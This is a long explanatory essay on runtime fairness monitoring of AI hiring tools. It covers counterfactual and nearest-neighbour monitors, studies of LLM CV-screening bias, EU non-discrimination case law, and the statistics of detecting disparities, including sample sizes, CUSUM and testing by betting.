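John has an average score, much higher than his counterpart's. Unica checks his file, sees an infamous online university and a test result of 13%, and rejects him. Eugene has a top score and his counterpart has an average one, but either score passes the threshold, so his outcome stays the same.

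Alexa's case is the best argument for the method. The tool has no data on race, and one wrong rejection among thousands would barely change a group's rate, yet Unica finds the problem before the rejection goes out. Alexa still has to do some research, because the monitor gives her only the pair of applicants and no explanation. John's case is less comfortable. He loses his chance because the search found a counterpart for him, and someone with an equally weak file could stay in the running if the search missed the violation.

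The university and the number of warnings are both invented. With a stricter contract, the monitor might have flagged 300 people instead of three. Biewer and colleagues describe the presentation as a toy example and don't claim that the method is ready for real use.

### Comparing applicants with those who came before

An employer can avoid synthetic applicants altogether by comparing each new applicant with earlier ones. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's framework already included a simple check of this kind. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, developed it into a tool called Clemont, which applies the following rule to every pair of decisions in the record:

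if d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d_out(P(x), P(x′)) ≤ δ

The fairness contract here sets f to δ up to the distance ε and leaves it unlimited beyond that. After each new decision, Clemont lists all past applicants who were within ε of the new one but received an output more than δ away. For a tool with only yes-or-no outputs, these are the earlier applicants who were nearly the same but got the opposite answer. A human expert can then examine the list.

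Finding these people is a fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search, a well-known problem in computer science. The simplest solution is to compare the new applicant with everyone in the record, which is fast enough when the record is short. For longer records, Clemont can use an index that repeatedly divides the past applicants into two halves, which lets it skip most of them. Rebuilding this index after every decision would take too long, so Clemont keeps recent applicants in a separate list, searches that list in full and rebuilds the index from time to time. Another version divides each feature, such as age, into intervals of width ε. It first looks for past applicants who fall into the same or a neighbouring interval on every feature, then calculates exact distances only for them.

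Gupta and colleagues tested the individual fairness check on three standard datasets, using models from two earlier research projects: German credit records (1,000 people), the Adult census data (48,800) and COMPAS (6,200). The monitor found violations for 0%, 0.1% and 1.8% of people respectively with ordinary models from one project, and for 2.9%, 23.2% and 55.4% with those from the other. Models trained to be fair generally did better. Each decision took less than 6 milliseconds to check on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, and comparing everyone with everyone was the fastest method at this size. In a separate speed test on 10.5 million records with artificial decisions, the best method depended on the number of features and the size of ε.

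The monitor is therefore probably fast enough for an employer, but it may issue too many warnings. At a warning rate of 55%, the overseer would have to review more than half of all files. Some of these warnings are unavoidable with a yes-or-no tool, because any cut-off separates people who are almost identical. As the record grows, an applicant near the cut-off becomes more likely to have a similar past applicant on the other side, so the share of flagged applicants can rise even if the tool stays the same.

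The search for synthetic applicants requires permission to query the tool many times, which a supplier may refuse. Clemont needs only the applicants' data and the decisions, but it has to store them all, whereas a group monitor can add each case to its totals and then delete it. If the supplier replaces the model, Clemont will compare new decisions with those of the old model, while the search gets both outputs from the same version.

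They also miss different violations. Clemont finds every violation in its record, but it cannot detect violations affecting the first applicants or people with unusual careers, who may have no near neighbours there. The search can detect these violations, but it may run out of time before it finds the relevant comparison.

This reflects a disagreement about who counts as a victim. Gupta and colleagues consider it an advantage that their monitor ignores unfair comparisons that never occur in practice. Baum, Biewer and colleagues had earlier argued in *Taming the AI Monster* for including them, because an overseer wants to find any unfairness towards an applicant and can't rely on someone with exactly the right details applying. Alexa's example supports them, since the tool would mark her down for her university whether or not anyone from the next university on the list applied that year. However,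 a real earlier applicant who was shortlisted with the same qualifications is stronger evidence than a made-up one, because nobody can dismiss him as implausible.

### When the application is a text

Grades and test results are easy to compare, but many hiring tools now work with free text. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe the usual steps. Software extracts information from the CV and the job description and converts it into lists of numbers. Then either the software scores how well the two match or a language model scores the match directly, and the recruiter receives a ranked shortlist.

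Measuring the distance between two CVs is much harder. For images, Gupta and colleagues use a second AI model that converts each picture into numbers representing its content, and they plan to try something similar with text. This could go badly wrong with CVs, because "holds a nursing licence" and "has applied for a nursing licence" are similarly worded but describe very different qualifications.

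Researchers who test language models mostly get around the problem by changing one thing that shouldn't matter and keeping everything else the same. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, changed the writing and layout. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five ways: as a plain list, with redundant phrases, in paragraphs, in prose polished in the style of an AI assistant, and jumbled as if software had extracted the text from a file. An automatic check rejected any version that lost a fact or added a skill, and 505 of the 510 versions passed.

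Six small open models then scored each CV separately. Chen and Xiao compared the scores of two candidates for the same job and checked whether the result changed when both CVs appeared in a different form. It changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at recognising the stronger candidate, doing so in 78% of comparisons, but the result still changed in 29.6% of its cases.

These figures somewhat overstate the danger to a clearly better candidate, because about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified and a shift from a tie to a narrow lead counts as a change of verdict. The models are also small by current standards. Even so, a difference in formatting is very clearly irrelevant, and any reasonable fairness contract would set its distance close to zero.

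In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four language models write nearly a million short summaries of 1,073 artificial CVs. They varied only the applicant's name, using names typical of eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing how well the applicant suited the job. Two models then acted as recruiters and rated the applicants from 1 to 10.

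When GPT-4o-mini rated applicants from the fourth sentence alone, its ratings did not differ significantly between the eight groups, so a group monitor would have raised no alarm. Yet for 14% of the CVs, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart, although only the name had changed. With a pass mark of 6, two randomly chosen names for the same CV led to one pass and one fail 8.8% of the time. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability, meaning that the name changes the result for an individual but no group consistently gains or loses.

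This is the clearest evidence that group monitoring can miss something that matters to individuals, but the set-up was unusual, since few recruiters would decide based on one sentence. With the whole summary, the share of CVs with a difference of two or more points fell to 5.9%, close to the 5.4% for ratings of the CV itself. When the models rated the CVs directly, some groups did consistently better than others, which is what a group monitor is designed to find.

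Nghiem and colleagues also ran the models twice on the same CV with the same name and looked for unusually large changes in the wording of the assessment. Of the cases in which changing the name had a large effect on the wording, 72% to 88% were also unstable when the name stayed the same. An employer could therefore use a simple check, running each CV twice and sending the unstable cases to a human, without knowing anyone's group or defining a distance between applicants. This would flag roughly a fifth of all cases. The finding also makes a name-swap test on a single applicant harder to interpret, because much of the apparent reaction to the name may be instability that the model would show on that CV anyway.

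*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes a suitable design for tools that rank applicants. The experimenters add one signal to a CV, either by stating a trait such as ethnicity at the top or by using a name that suggests it. They then rescore that CV while keeping everyone else's scores fixed, so any change in the applicant's rank must come from the new score. A live monitor could do the same with one extra query for each signal.

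Writing realistic CV variants by hand is expensive, especially if the employer must repeat the work whenever the model changes. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to write them. A model that adds a sign of age or disability may also make the candidate sound less qualified, so they generate a neutral CV first and add the sign in a separate step. If a language model also ranks the candidates, they recommend using a different family of models to write the CVs.

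In their demonstration, with 100 candidates and nine types of signal, the scores and shortlists stayed within the set tolerances. Two ranking measures gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral version with no added signal. These borderline results look more like noise than bias, which is a reason to run a neutral comparison alongside every such check.

All of these language-model studies audited prepared CVs rather than monitoring a tool in live use. They still suggest that a practical monitor for free text would make a few planned changes to each CV, since a random search through possible texts would mostly produce nonsense.

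### Who sets the distances, and other objections

The monitor's alarms depend on the distance measure. Suppose a tool deducts many points for a two-year career break. The monitor will not raise an alarm if the contract treats the break as a large difference between applicants, but it may raise one over every parent who took time off if the contract treats the break as irrelevant. An employer could choose the first contract and present the absence of alarms as evidence of fairness.

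Biewer and colleagues accept that there is no general recipe for making this choice. They want authorities and certifiers to share responsibility for it, and they say a contract shouldn't be tailored to particular applicants. The best defence of the method is that the contract puts the choice in writing, where others can challenge it. Group monitors depend on similar choices, such as which factors count as legitimate in conditional parity, but these are usually easier to explain to an outsider than a formula for the distance between two people.

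A search among synthetic applicants can also produce people who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years of professional experience. Biewer and colleagues prefer this to leaving out realistic people, because a competent overseer can dismiss an absurd comparison but can't notice a missing one. This works as long as absurd comparisons are rare. Each one takes up the overseer's time, and because the monitor returns only the lowest score, an absurd counterpart can also hide a realistic one. A check like Chen and Xiao's, which rejects unsuitable variants before the tool scores them, would reduce both problems.

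How long the queries take depends mostly on the tool. A formula with three inputs can score thousands of synthetic applicants in a moment. If a language model takes one second per CV, 1,000 queries take about 17 minutes for each real applicant, or nearly 12 days for 1,000 applicants if the queries run one after another. A time limit shortens the search but makes it miss more violations. Running each CV twice, or with a few different names, takes far less time, but it can find only the kinds of unfairness that somebody thought to test for.

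Applicants could also exploit the results. A synthetic counterpart with a better score shows an applicant what to change to score higher, which may be a detail that has nothing to do with the job. Biewer and colleagues therefore suggest limiting access to the results, but this would hide them from rejected applicants, who have the strongest interest in seeing them. It also may not prevent much gaming, since Chen and Xiao's findings suggest that applicants can already change their chances by having an AI assistant rewrite their CVs.

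The most serious limitation is that individual checks can miss patterns that affect a whole group. If a tool deducts a few points for each year of career break, similar applicants will always get similar scores, so the tool can satisfy its contract. But if women take more breaks than men, they will score lower on average. Biewer and colleagues say that their monitor doesn't cover group unfairness. They propose storing its results and checking later whether members of some groups receive negative scores from the monitor more often. For example, negative scores for 12 of 400 applicants from group B and 6 of 600 from group A would be rates of 3% and 1%, which would justify a closer look. Whoever analysed the stored results would need to know each applicant's group, but the overseer wouldn't. Even this analysis would miss the career-break problem, because no individual comparison breaks the contract.

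## The case that a number cannot settle whether a system discriminates

If an employer's system marks people down for career breaks, a group monitor would report the resulting gap between women and men. But a court would also want to know whether the employer has a good reason to penalise such breaks, and counting decisions cannot establish that. Some legal scholars argue more generally that discrimination is a judgement about comparisons and reasons, so a measured gap can neither prove it nor rule it out.

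### What EU law means by discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnic origin. It doesn't require bad intent, and the law allows only a few exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people from a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The employer has a broader defence in this case, because the rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

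Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, illustrate the difference with *Kalliri*, a case about a police force that required recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule didn't mention sex, so it didn't discriminate directly, but it excluded far more women than men.

A hiring tool could discriminate directly or indirectly. Weerts and colleagues discuss a CV-screening tool that Amazon developed and says it never used. Amazon had mostly hired men for technical jobs, and the tool learned to mark down CVs that mentioned a women's chess team or a women's college. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats a criterion as direct discrimination if it is inseparably linked to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. The Court did not find such a link between country of birth and ethnic origin, and it is unclear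 whether it would find one between attending a women's college and sex. A monitor would show the same gap in either case, but the employer might be able to defend indirect discrimination by showing that the tool predicts performance well, a defence that isn't available for direct discrimination.

In court, the claimant must first present enough evidence for a judge to presume discrimination (a prima facie case). For indirect discrimination, the claimant must identify a comparison group and a particular disadvantage. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, who must show that the gap is unrelated to the protected attribute or that the practice is justified.

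The evidence at the first stage doesn't have to be statistical. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that her university's exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that her experience, together with published research on face recognition, was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university. An employer's refusal to provide relevant information can also help shift it.

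### Why there is no fixed threshold

The EU's non-discrimination directives don't say how large a disadvantage must be. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed the case law and found mostly phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". These are the main figures they found:

| Case | Figures | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| *Rinner-Kühn* | 89% of those affected were women | Discrimination presumed |
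| *Schönheit* | 87.9% of part-time workers were women | Prima facie case |
| *Gerster* | 87% of part-time workers were women | Prima facie case |
| *Moreno* | 80% of those affected were women | Prima facie case |
| *Nolte* | 60% of those affected were women | Probably not enough, according to the Court's adviser |
| *Seymour-Smith* | 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition | Not a considerable difference on the face of it |

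The last case concerned a British rule that only people with two years in a job could claim compensation for unfair dismissal. The share of women who met this condition was 8.5 points lower than the share of men, not far from the 10-point gap in the running example. The difference looks small because the Court compared the shares who met the condition. 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men did not meet it, so women were 38% more likely to fail the condition.

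In the same judgment, the Court said that a smaller gap could be enough if the figures showed "a persistent and relatively constant disparity over a long period". It also warned against relying on chance or short-term effects. A runtime monitor is well suited to producing such evidence because it tracks the gap from month to month. But the Court didn't say how long or how constant the disparity must be.

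The relevant population also depends on the case. The Court rejected figures on part-time work in Berlin because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany, while a German court accepted figures for Bavaria because the rule in its case covered only Bavarian civil servants. If a supplier rents the same hiring tool to 50 employers, someone has to decide whether to calculate the gap for one vacancy, one employer or all 50, and the results may differ.

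The direction of a gap can matter. In *YS v NK*, a pension cut mostly affected men because men had held more of the well-paid jobs. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, reasoned that the cut reflected an existing inequality in men's favour and didn't make it worse, so it required less justification. Weerts and colleagues conclude that one should ask whether a practice reinforces an inequality built into society. The usual formula for demographic parity can't make this distinction because it takes the absolute difference between two rates, so a gap of 10 points counts the same whichever group is behind.

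### The argument against automating fairness

Wachter and colleagues call the courts' approach contextual equality. In each case, judges decide whom the disputed rule affects, which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare that group with, whether the harm is serious enough and what evidence to admit. The answers differ between countries and change over time. Wachter and colleagues regard most of this flexibility as deliberate and desirable. A developer who writes a tolerance of 10 points into a program makes these decisions for everyone the program assesses, without a judge's authority to make them.

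Wachter and colleagues partly agree with the objection that inconsistent courts are a poor model. They show that judges have often ignored the Court's advice to compare both the people who benefit from a rule and those who lose out. They also warn that too much flexibility lets employers pick whichever measure makes their system look best.

Wachter and colleagues still support measurement, and they want courts to use a standard set of statistics. Victims of human prejudice may notice a remark or a pattern, but an applicant rejected by an algorithm usually sees nothing suspicious. Judges have a sense of who tends to work part-time, but little idea which protected attributes correlate with a person's browsing history. Statistics will therefore matter more in cases about algorithms.

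They find two tests in the existing case law. Let D be the protected group's share of the people who lose out, and A its share of those who benefit:

demographic disparity: D > A

negative dominance: D > 50% > A

In the running example, group B makes up 320 of the 740 rejected applicants (43%) and 80 of the 260 shortlisted applicants (31%). This is demographic disparity but not negative dominance, because group B isn't a majority of those rejected. The negative dominance test worked tolerably well in early cases about women, who are about half the population, but it gives minorities very little protection. A company with 100 White and 10 Black employees could disadvantage all the Black employees and still pass if it also disadvantaged 10 White employees.

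Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity, which makes the first comparison among people who share a legitimate attribute R, such as the post they applied for:

D_R > A_R

This is conditional parity in a different form, because if both groups have the same success rate within a post, each group makes up the same share of the successful applicants for that post as of the unsuccessful ones. To summarise several posts, one averages the shares, weighting each post by its number of applicants. Wachter and colleagues want courts to see the size of the disparity without a pass or fail result. They call this an early warning system and say only a court can decide whether a disparity is illegal.

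### Two departments, two answers

Suppose a university has two departments. X admits 60% of its applicants and Y admits 20%, with the same rates for men and women.

| | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department X | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Department Y | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

Overall, the university admits 52% of men and 28% of women. Women are 35% of those admitted and 60% of those rejected, so the figures meet both tests for a disparity. But within department X, women are 20% of both the admitted and the rejected, and within department Y they are 80% of both. The weighted average of women's share across the two departments is 50% for both groups, so the conditional disparity is zero.

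This is Simpson's paradox, as with the two posts, and which figure matters depends on whether the department is a legitimate factor. If applicants chose freely and Y can teach only a few students, the university has a reasonable defence. But if the university has funded X generously for years and kept Y small, a rejected woman could challenge the way it distributes places. The admissions data would look the same in both cases.

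Something similar happened in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues examined in 1975. The university had admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Wachter and colleagues recalculated the figures for six departments, where women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. When they weighted the figures by department, women were 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight advantage for women.

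But the average does not show the gap in one department, which admitted 89 of 108 women (82%) and 512 of 825 men (62%). Wachter and colleagues attribute the differences between departments to chance, but this one is about four standard errors wide, far too large to be chance. Even the cautious pointwise intervals that Henzinger and colleagues use would not overlap. This is a good reason to report an interval for each department alongside the summary figure.

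Breaking down the numbers can also reveal a gap that doesn't show in the total. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the hiring service of Barcelona's public employment agency, using about 497,000 records that each paired a candidate with a vacancy. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which looks balanced. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, it shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. There was no such gap for part-time or low-paid jobs.

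The records contained no information on qualifications, so the gaps may have an innocent explanation. But a monitor with a tolerance of 10 percentage points would not have raised an alarm over them. The gaps look much worse as ratios, because women's chances were 76% of men's for full-time jobs and 79% for the middle salary band, both below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Galdón-Clavell notes that EU and Spanish law have no such figure.

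The Barcelona data also show how the choice of a legitimate factor can go wrong. The agency's staff, not the candidates, chose the vacancies, and they matched women with jobs whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower. A monitor that compared only men and women matched with the same vacancy would not detect this difference.

### Measures that take the past as correct

Using some measures implies a judgement about the past, even without anyone choosing a factor. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a measure bias preserving if a perfect predictor of the recorded outcomes would always satisfy it. Of the 20 measures in a 2018 survey, 13 are bias preserving, including equalized odds. They call the rest, including demographic parity and conditional parity, bias transforming because using them requires someone to decide which differences to accept.

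Suppose 133 of the 400 applicants from group B could do the job well, but the managers who labelled the data recognised only 100 of them. A tool that reproduced the managers' labels perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, and the 33 capable applicants the managers missed would count as correct rejections.

In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to award grades after exams were cancelled during the pandemic. The algorithm matched each school's grades to its past results, as its designers intended, but this held back strong pupils at schools that had previously done badly. Black, Asian and other minority ethnic pupils lost out disproportionately.

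Wachter and colleagues argue that using bias-preserving measures to make decisions in a field with a history of inequality can create a prima facie case of indirect discrimination. They recommend bias-transforming measures for such decisions because EU law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. They accept both kinds of measure for diagnosis alone, so their criticism applies less to monitors, which only report. Even so, an employer who monitored only equalized odds could easily miss the 33 people above.

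Wachter and colleagues' division between bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures is also less clear-cut than the names suggest. They note that equalized odds is conditional parity with the recorded outcome as the legitimate factor. If an employer used applicants' previous salaries as the factor instead, the measure would be classed as bias transforming, but it would carry over the gender pay gap. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers may choose convenient factors, and they want developers to publish their choice so that others can challenge it.

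### Why one tool cannot satisfy every measure

An employer can't avoid the choice by asking the tool to satisfy all the measures at once. Suppose the employer wants equalized odds and also wants a place on the shortlist to be equally reliable for both groups, meaning that the same share of shortlisted people turn out to be qualified. Let p be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, its base rate. Then

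share of shortlisted who are qualified = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the running example, p is one third for group A and one quarter for group B. If the tool had group A's error rates for both groups, 140 of the 180 people it shortlisted from group A would be qualified, or 78%, but only 70 of the 100 from group B. A recruiter would have some reason to trust the tool less when it recommends someone from group B.

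Shortlisting only 20 unqualified people from group B would raise the share of its shortlisted people who are qualified to 78%, but its false positive rate would then be 6.7% instead of 10%, which breaks equalized odds. When base rates differ and error rates are equal, shortlisted people in one group are more likely to be qualified than those in the other, unless the tool never shortlists an unqualified person. Similarly, a score can't in general mean the same thing for both groups while their error rates are also equal. Weerts and colleagues trace these conflicts to the assumptions behind the measures. Under equalized odds, the recorded difference in qualifications can justify unequal results, but under demographic parity it can't.

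Some researchers would still prefer the law to name its measures. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, which is based on the Commission's 2021 proposal, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain that the Act addresses bias without specifying how to measure it. They argue that this omission exposes companies to liability and deters investment. They propose a public dashboard where companies would report demographic parity, equalized odds and other measures, with a mark showing whether an independent body had checked the figures.

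Standard definitions would make it harder for an employer to invent a flattering measure and would let outsiders compare products. But the dashboard wouldn't resolve the conflict between measures. When base rates differ, at least one will normally show a gap, and Teodorescu and colleagues leave the user to choose the criteria that suit the application.

New York City's published audits also warrant some caution. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study which found that only 5% of 391 employers covered by the city's audit law had posted an audit report. Of those reports, 96% gave ratios above 80%. Most hiring tools there may be fine, but employers with bad results also have a reason not to post them.

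### What lies outside the monitor's view

Unfairness can occur before the point at which a monitor starts collecting data. In *Feryn*, an employer had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants. The Court of Justice found a prima facie case of direct discrimination without proof that he had turned anyone away, because the announcement was likely to discourage people from applying. A monitor on his hiring tool might have shown no gap between groups.

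Galdón-Clavell followed the Barcelona service through seven stages, from the employer's job description to the final choice. An employer might ask for more experience than the job requires. A staff member then turned the description into search terms without recording them. The search platform also let staff filter by sex and age, and those filters weren't recorded either. The platform returned only matching profiles, so the agency couldn't tell who had been left out or whether they were suitable.

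People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were absent from the data. They may never have registered, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the records. A monitor can't calculate a shortlisting rate for a group with no applicants in the data. It could raise an alarm only if someone had supplied the city's population figures and configured it to check for people of that age.

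How an employer gathers its data matters too. A company might train a tool on records of which employees passed probation. The records cover only people its managers chose to hire, and some of those who failed may have faced hostile colleagues. The monitor can compare the tool's decisions with the probation results, but those results don't show why someone failed.

Finally, people act on the output. The Barcelona agency sent its shortlists to employers, who held the interviews and made the final decisions. The agency didn't systematically collect the results. An employer could receive a balanced shortlist and interview only the men, or a careful recruiter might correct a biased ranking. In either case, the monitored gap would not reliably reflect who got the job.

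Monitoring more stages is part of the solution. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous evaluation of the whole process, which would require the agency to keep records of searches and employers to report whom they hired. This evaluation would still miss people who never applied.

### Evidence instead of verdicts

Supporters of monitoring can reply that they never meant to replace judges. A monitor reports a gap, and a court decides whether it is unlawful. This is a good answer to the claim that fairness can't be automated, and it is close to what Wachter and colleagues themselves propose. A monitor's records could be especially useful to claimants. The Court of Justice has twice held that a defendant need not release other people's personal data to help a claimant prove her case, so a rejected applicant may be unable to calculate a shortlisting rate. A regulator with a monitor could supply that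 rate, but the applicant gains much less if only the employer has access to the monitor.

The reply works less well when a monitor raises no alarm. Whoever sets the tolerance decides which gaps deserve attention, and most people will take the absence of an alarm to mean that the system is fair. In Barcelona, the absence of an alarm would have reassured people for five years. Publishing the rates for each group and type of job, along with the tolerance and the factors used, would reduce this risk by letting others draw their own conclusions.

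The figures may also not match what the law protects. Galdón-Clavell found that the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women aged 46 to 55 and 13.3% of men of the same age. In *Parris*, the Court of Justice refused to recognise discrimination based on a combination of two attributes when the claimant couldn't prove it for either one alone. A monitor can therefore detect a disadvantage for older women that a court might not recognise as discrimination. Conversely, an employer could close the gap in the running example by cutting group A's shortlisting rate from 30% to 20%. The monitor would report parity, although group B's chances would be no better. Weerts and colleagues point out that the Court has generally required employers to extend an advantage to the group that lacked it rather than take it away from everyone else.

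Justification is the hardest part for a monitor to help with. An employer who could achieve the same aim with a less discriminatory method must use it, but a record of the tool's decisions doesn't show what a different tool would have done. To find out whether the deduction for career breaks is necessary, someone would have to score the same applications without it, compare the two shortlists, and check whether the people who gained a place could do the job.

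## How many decisions it takes to detect a disparity

A rejected applicant gains little from a warning that comes three years later, and an employer will soon ignore a monitor that often raises alarms over chance variation. Whether a monitor can be both prompt and reliable depends mainly on the size of the gap between groups, the size of the smaller group and how often somebody checks the results.

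Monitors make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm occurs when the monitor reports a gap that arose by chance between groups the tool treats alike. A missed disparity is a real gap that the monitor doesn't report. Statisticians cap the chance of a false alarm at a level called α, usually 5%. They then try to collect enough data to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. This chance of detection is called power. Raising the threshold for an alarm prevents some false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more real gaps, so reducing both mistakes at once takes more data.

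### One check of 1,000 applications

In the running example, the tool shortlisted 30% of 600 people from group A and 20% of 400 from group B. If the true rate for both groups were the overall 26%, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.8 points. The actual gap of 10 points is about 3.5 times as large (z is about 3.5), and chance would produce one at least that big in about one in 2,400 samples. Anyone who tested the data once, at the end of the year, could be confident that the rates differ.

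The intervals that Henzinger and colleagues use lead to a different conclusion because they include zero. If the monitor splits the 5% error equally between the two groups, the pointwise interval for the gap is 10 ± 13 points and the uniform interval is about 10 ± 28 points.

The ordinary test needs fewer decisions to detect the same gap because it relies on the bell curve, which is a good approximation with hundreds of applicants. The pointwise interval doesn't need that approximation, but it allows for the most variable rate possible, 50%, and for errors in both groups that distort the gap in the same direction. This seems too cautious for a single check of 1,000 applications. It makes more sense for groups of 20 or 30, where the bell curve can be misleading, but the interval is then too wide to be very useful.

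When the groups are equal in size and the observed gap is 10 points, the pointwise interval excludes zero only once each group has about 880 people. If one group makes up 5% of applicants, the interval would exclude zero at about 6,600 applications, 330 of them from the smaller group. The smaller group needs fewer than 880 people because the monitor would already have an almost exact estimate of the larger group's rate. Many employers would take several years to receive 6,600 applications.

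An employer can work out in advance how much data an ordinary test needs. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that allows for groups of unequal size. For α = 5% and 80% power it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_A² / p + σ_B² / (1 − p)) / (τ − tolerance)²

where n is the total number of applicants, p is group A's share of them and τ is the real gap. For shortlisting rates, σ² is the group's rate times one minus the rate. For true positive rates, one divides this by the share of the group that is qualified, because only qualified applicants count. The running example gives these results:

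| Real gap to detect | Group B's share | Tolerance | Applications needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points in shortlisting | 40% | 0 | 590 |
| 10 points in shortlisting | 40% | 5 points | 2,400 |
| 10 points in shortlisting | 5% | 0 | 2,700 |
| 10 points in shortlisting | 5% | 5 points | 10,700 |
| 10 points in true positive rates | 40% | 0 | 2,700 |

The tolerance matters so much because the formula divides by the square of the distance between the real gap and the tolerance. Halving that distance quadruples the number of applications needed.

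Singh and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that predicts income from US census survey data. The model gave a favourable prediction to 44% of White people and 35% of Black people, and detecting this gap would take 855 people. Detecting an 11-point gap in true positive rates would take 1,379. These figures assume that the auditor picks roughly equal numbers from each group, but a monitor can't choose who applies. Black people were 7% of this dataset, and with that mix, the same formula gives about 3,400 people to detect the gap in favourable predictions.

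The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a tool is fair, because the monitor may simply have too little data. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company checking its own model might reverse the test and presume the model unfair until the data show otherwise. This would take more data. If a tool shortlists exactly 25% of both groups, with the same 60:40 split, it would take about 3,300 applicants to show with 80% power that the gap is within 5 points either way.

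### Checking after every decision

All these numbers apply to a single test of the data, at a time fixed beforehand. A monitor that runs the ordinary test after every decision risks a false alarm each time. For a perfectly fair tool, ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time, and a hundred tests about 37% of the time. The risk grows more slowly than the number of tests because each test reuses most of the earlier data. But a false alarm becomes certain if the testing never stops, as in the fair coin example.

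One remedy is to give each successive test a smaller share of the 5%, as Albarghouthi and Vinitsky do for their intervals. But if the first batch of applicants gets 2.5% and the share halves each time, the fifth batch gets only 0.16%, and a gap must be very large to be detected at that level.

Commercial tools often test each period's data separately. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates its bias measures for each scheduled window of live data and sends an alert when that window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. A modest gap that persists for a year may never be clear enough in any single month to trigger an alert.

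A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at catching such gaps. Each month, the monitor subtracts an allowance from the measured gap and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. With an allowance of 5 points and an alarm at 10, a steady gap of 7 points would set off the alarm in the fifth month. A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually give a false alarm, so designers choose the average time until that happens. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies the method to error gaps in clinical risk models, reports this average and the delay before a real change sets off the alarm, but describes the work as an initial probe. An employer could accept one false alarm every five years, but a regulator who intends to act on a single alarm would probably prefer a limit on the chance of any false alarm during the whole run.

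### Testing by betting

In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) offer such a limit without the very wide intervals. They imagine a gambler who suspects the tool is unfair and bets on its decisions before seeing them.

She starts with a stake of 1. In each round she takes one applicant from each group and chooses a number λ between −½ and ½. A positive λ is a bet that the tool will shortlist the applicant from group A and reject the one from group B, while a negative λ is a bet on the opposite. When she sees the two decisions, her stake changes to

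new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(D_A − D_B))

where D is 1 for a shortlisted applicant and 0 for a rejected one. Suppose she always chooses λ = 0.25. If the tool shortlists the applicant from A and rejects the one from B, her stake rises to 1.25. If it then rejects both, nothing changes. If it next rejects the applicant from A and shortlists the one from B, she loses a quarter of her stake and has 0.94 left.

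If the tool shortlists both groups at the same rate, no choice of λ gives her an advantage, and her expected stake stays at 1. Her chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, since otherwise she could stop there and come out ahead on average. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. The chance of a false alarm is at most α over the whole run, even if the employer checks the stake after every round.

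If the rates differ, the right bets make the stake grow. With rates of 30% and 20% and λ = 0.25, the stake typically grows by about 1.3% per round and reaches 20 after roughly 225 rounds. If 40% of applicants come from group B, that takes about 560 applications, close to the number the ordinary test needs. But this calculation assumes the gambler bets in the right direction with nearly the best λ. The actual method starts with λ = 0 and adjusts it after each round based on the results so far, so it will usually take longer.

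How much longer is hard to estimate from the theory alone. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected wait grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. But the constants in their proof are very large. For a 10-point gap and α = 5%, the proof guarantees only that the average wait is at most about 103,000 rounds, which is too loose a bound to be useful to an employer.

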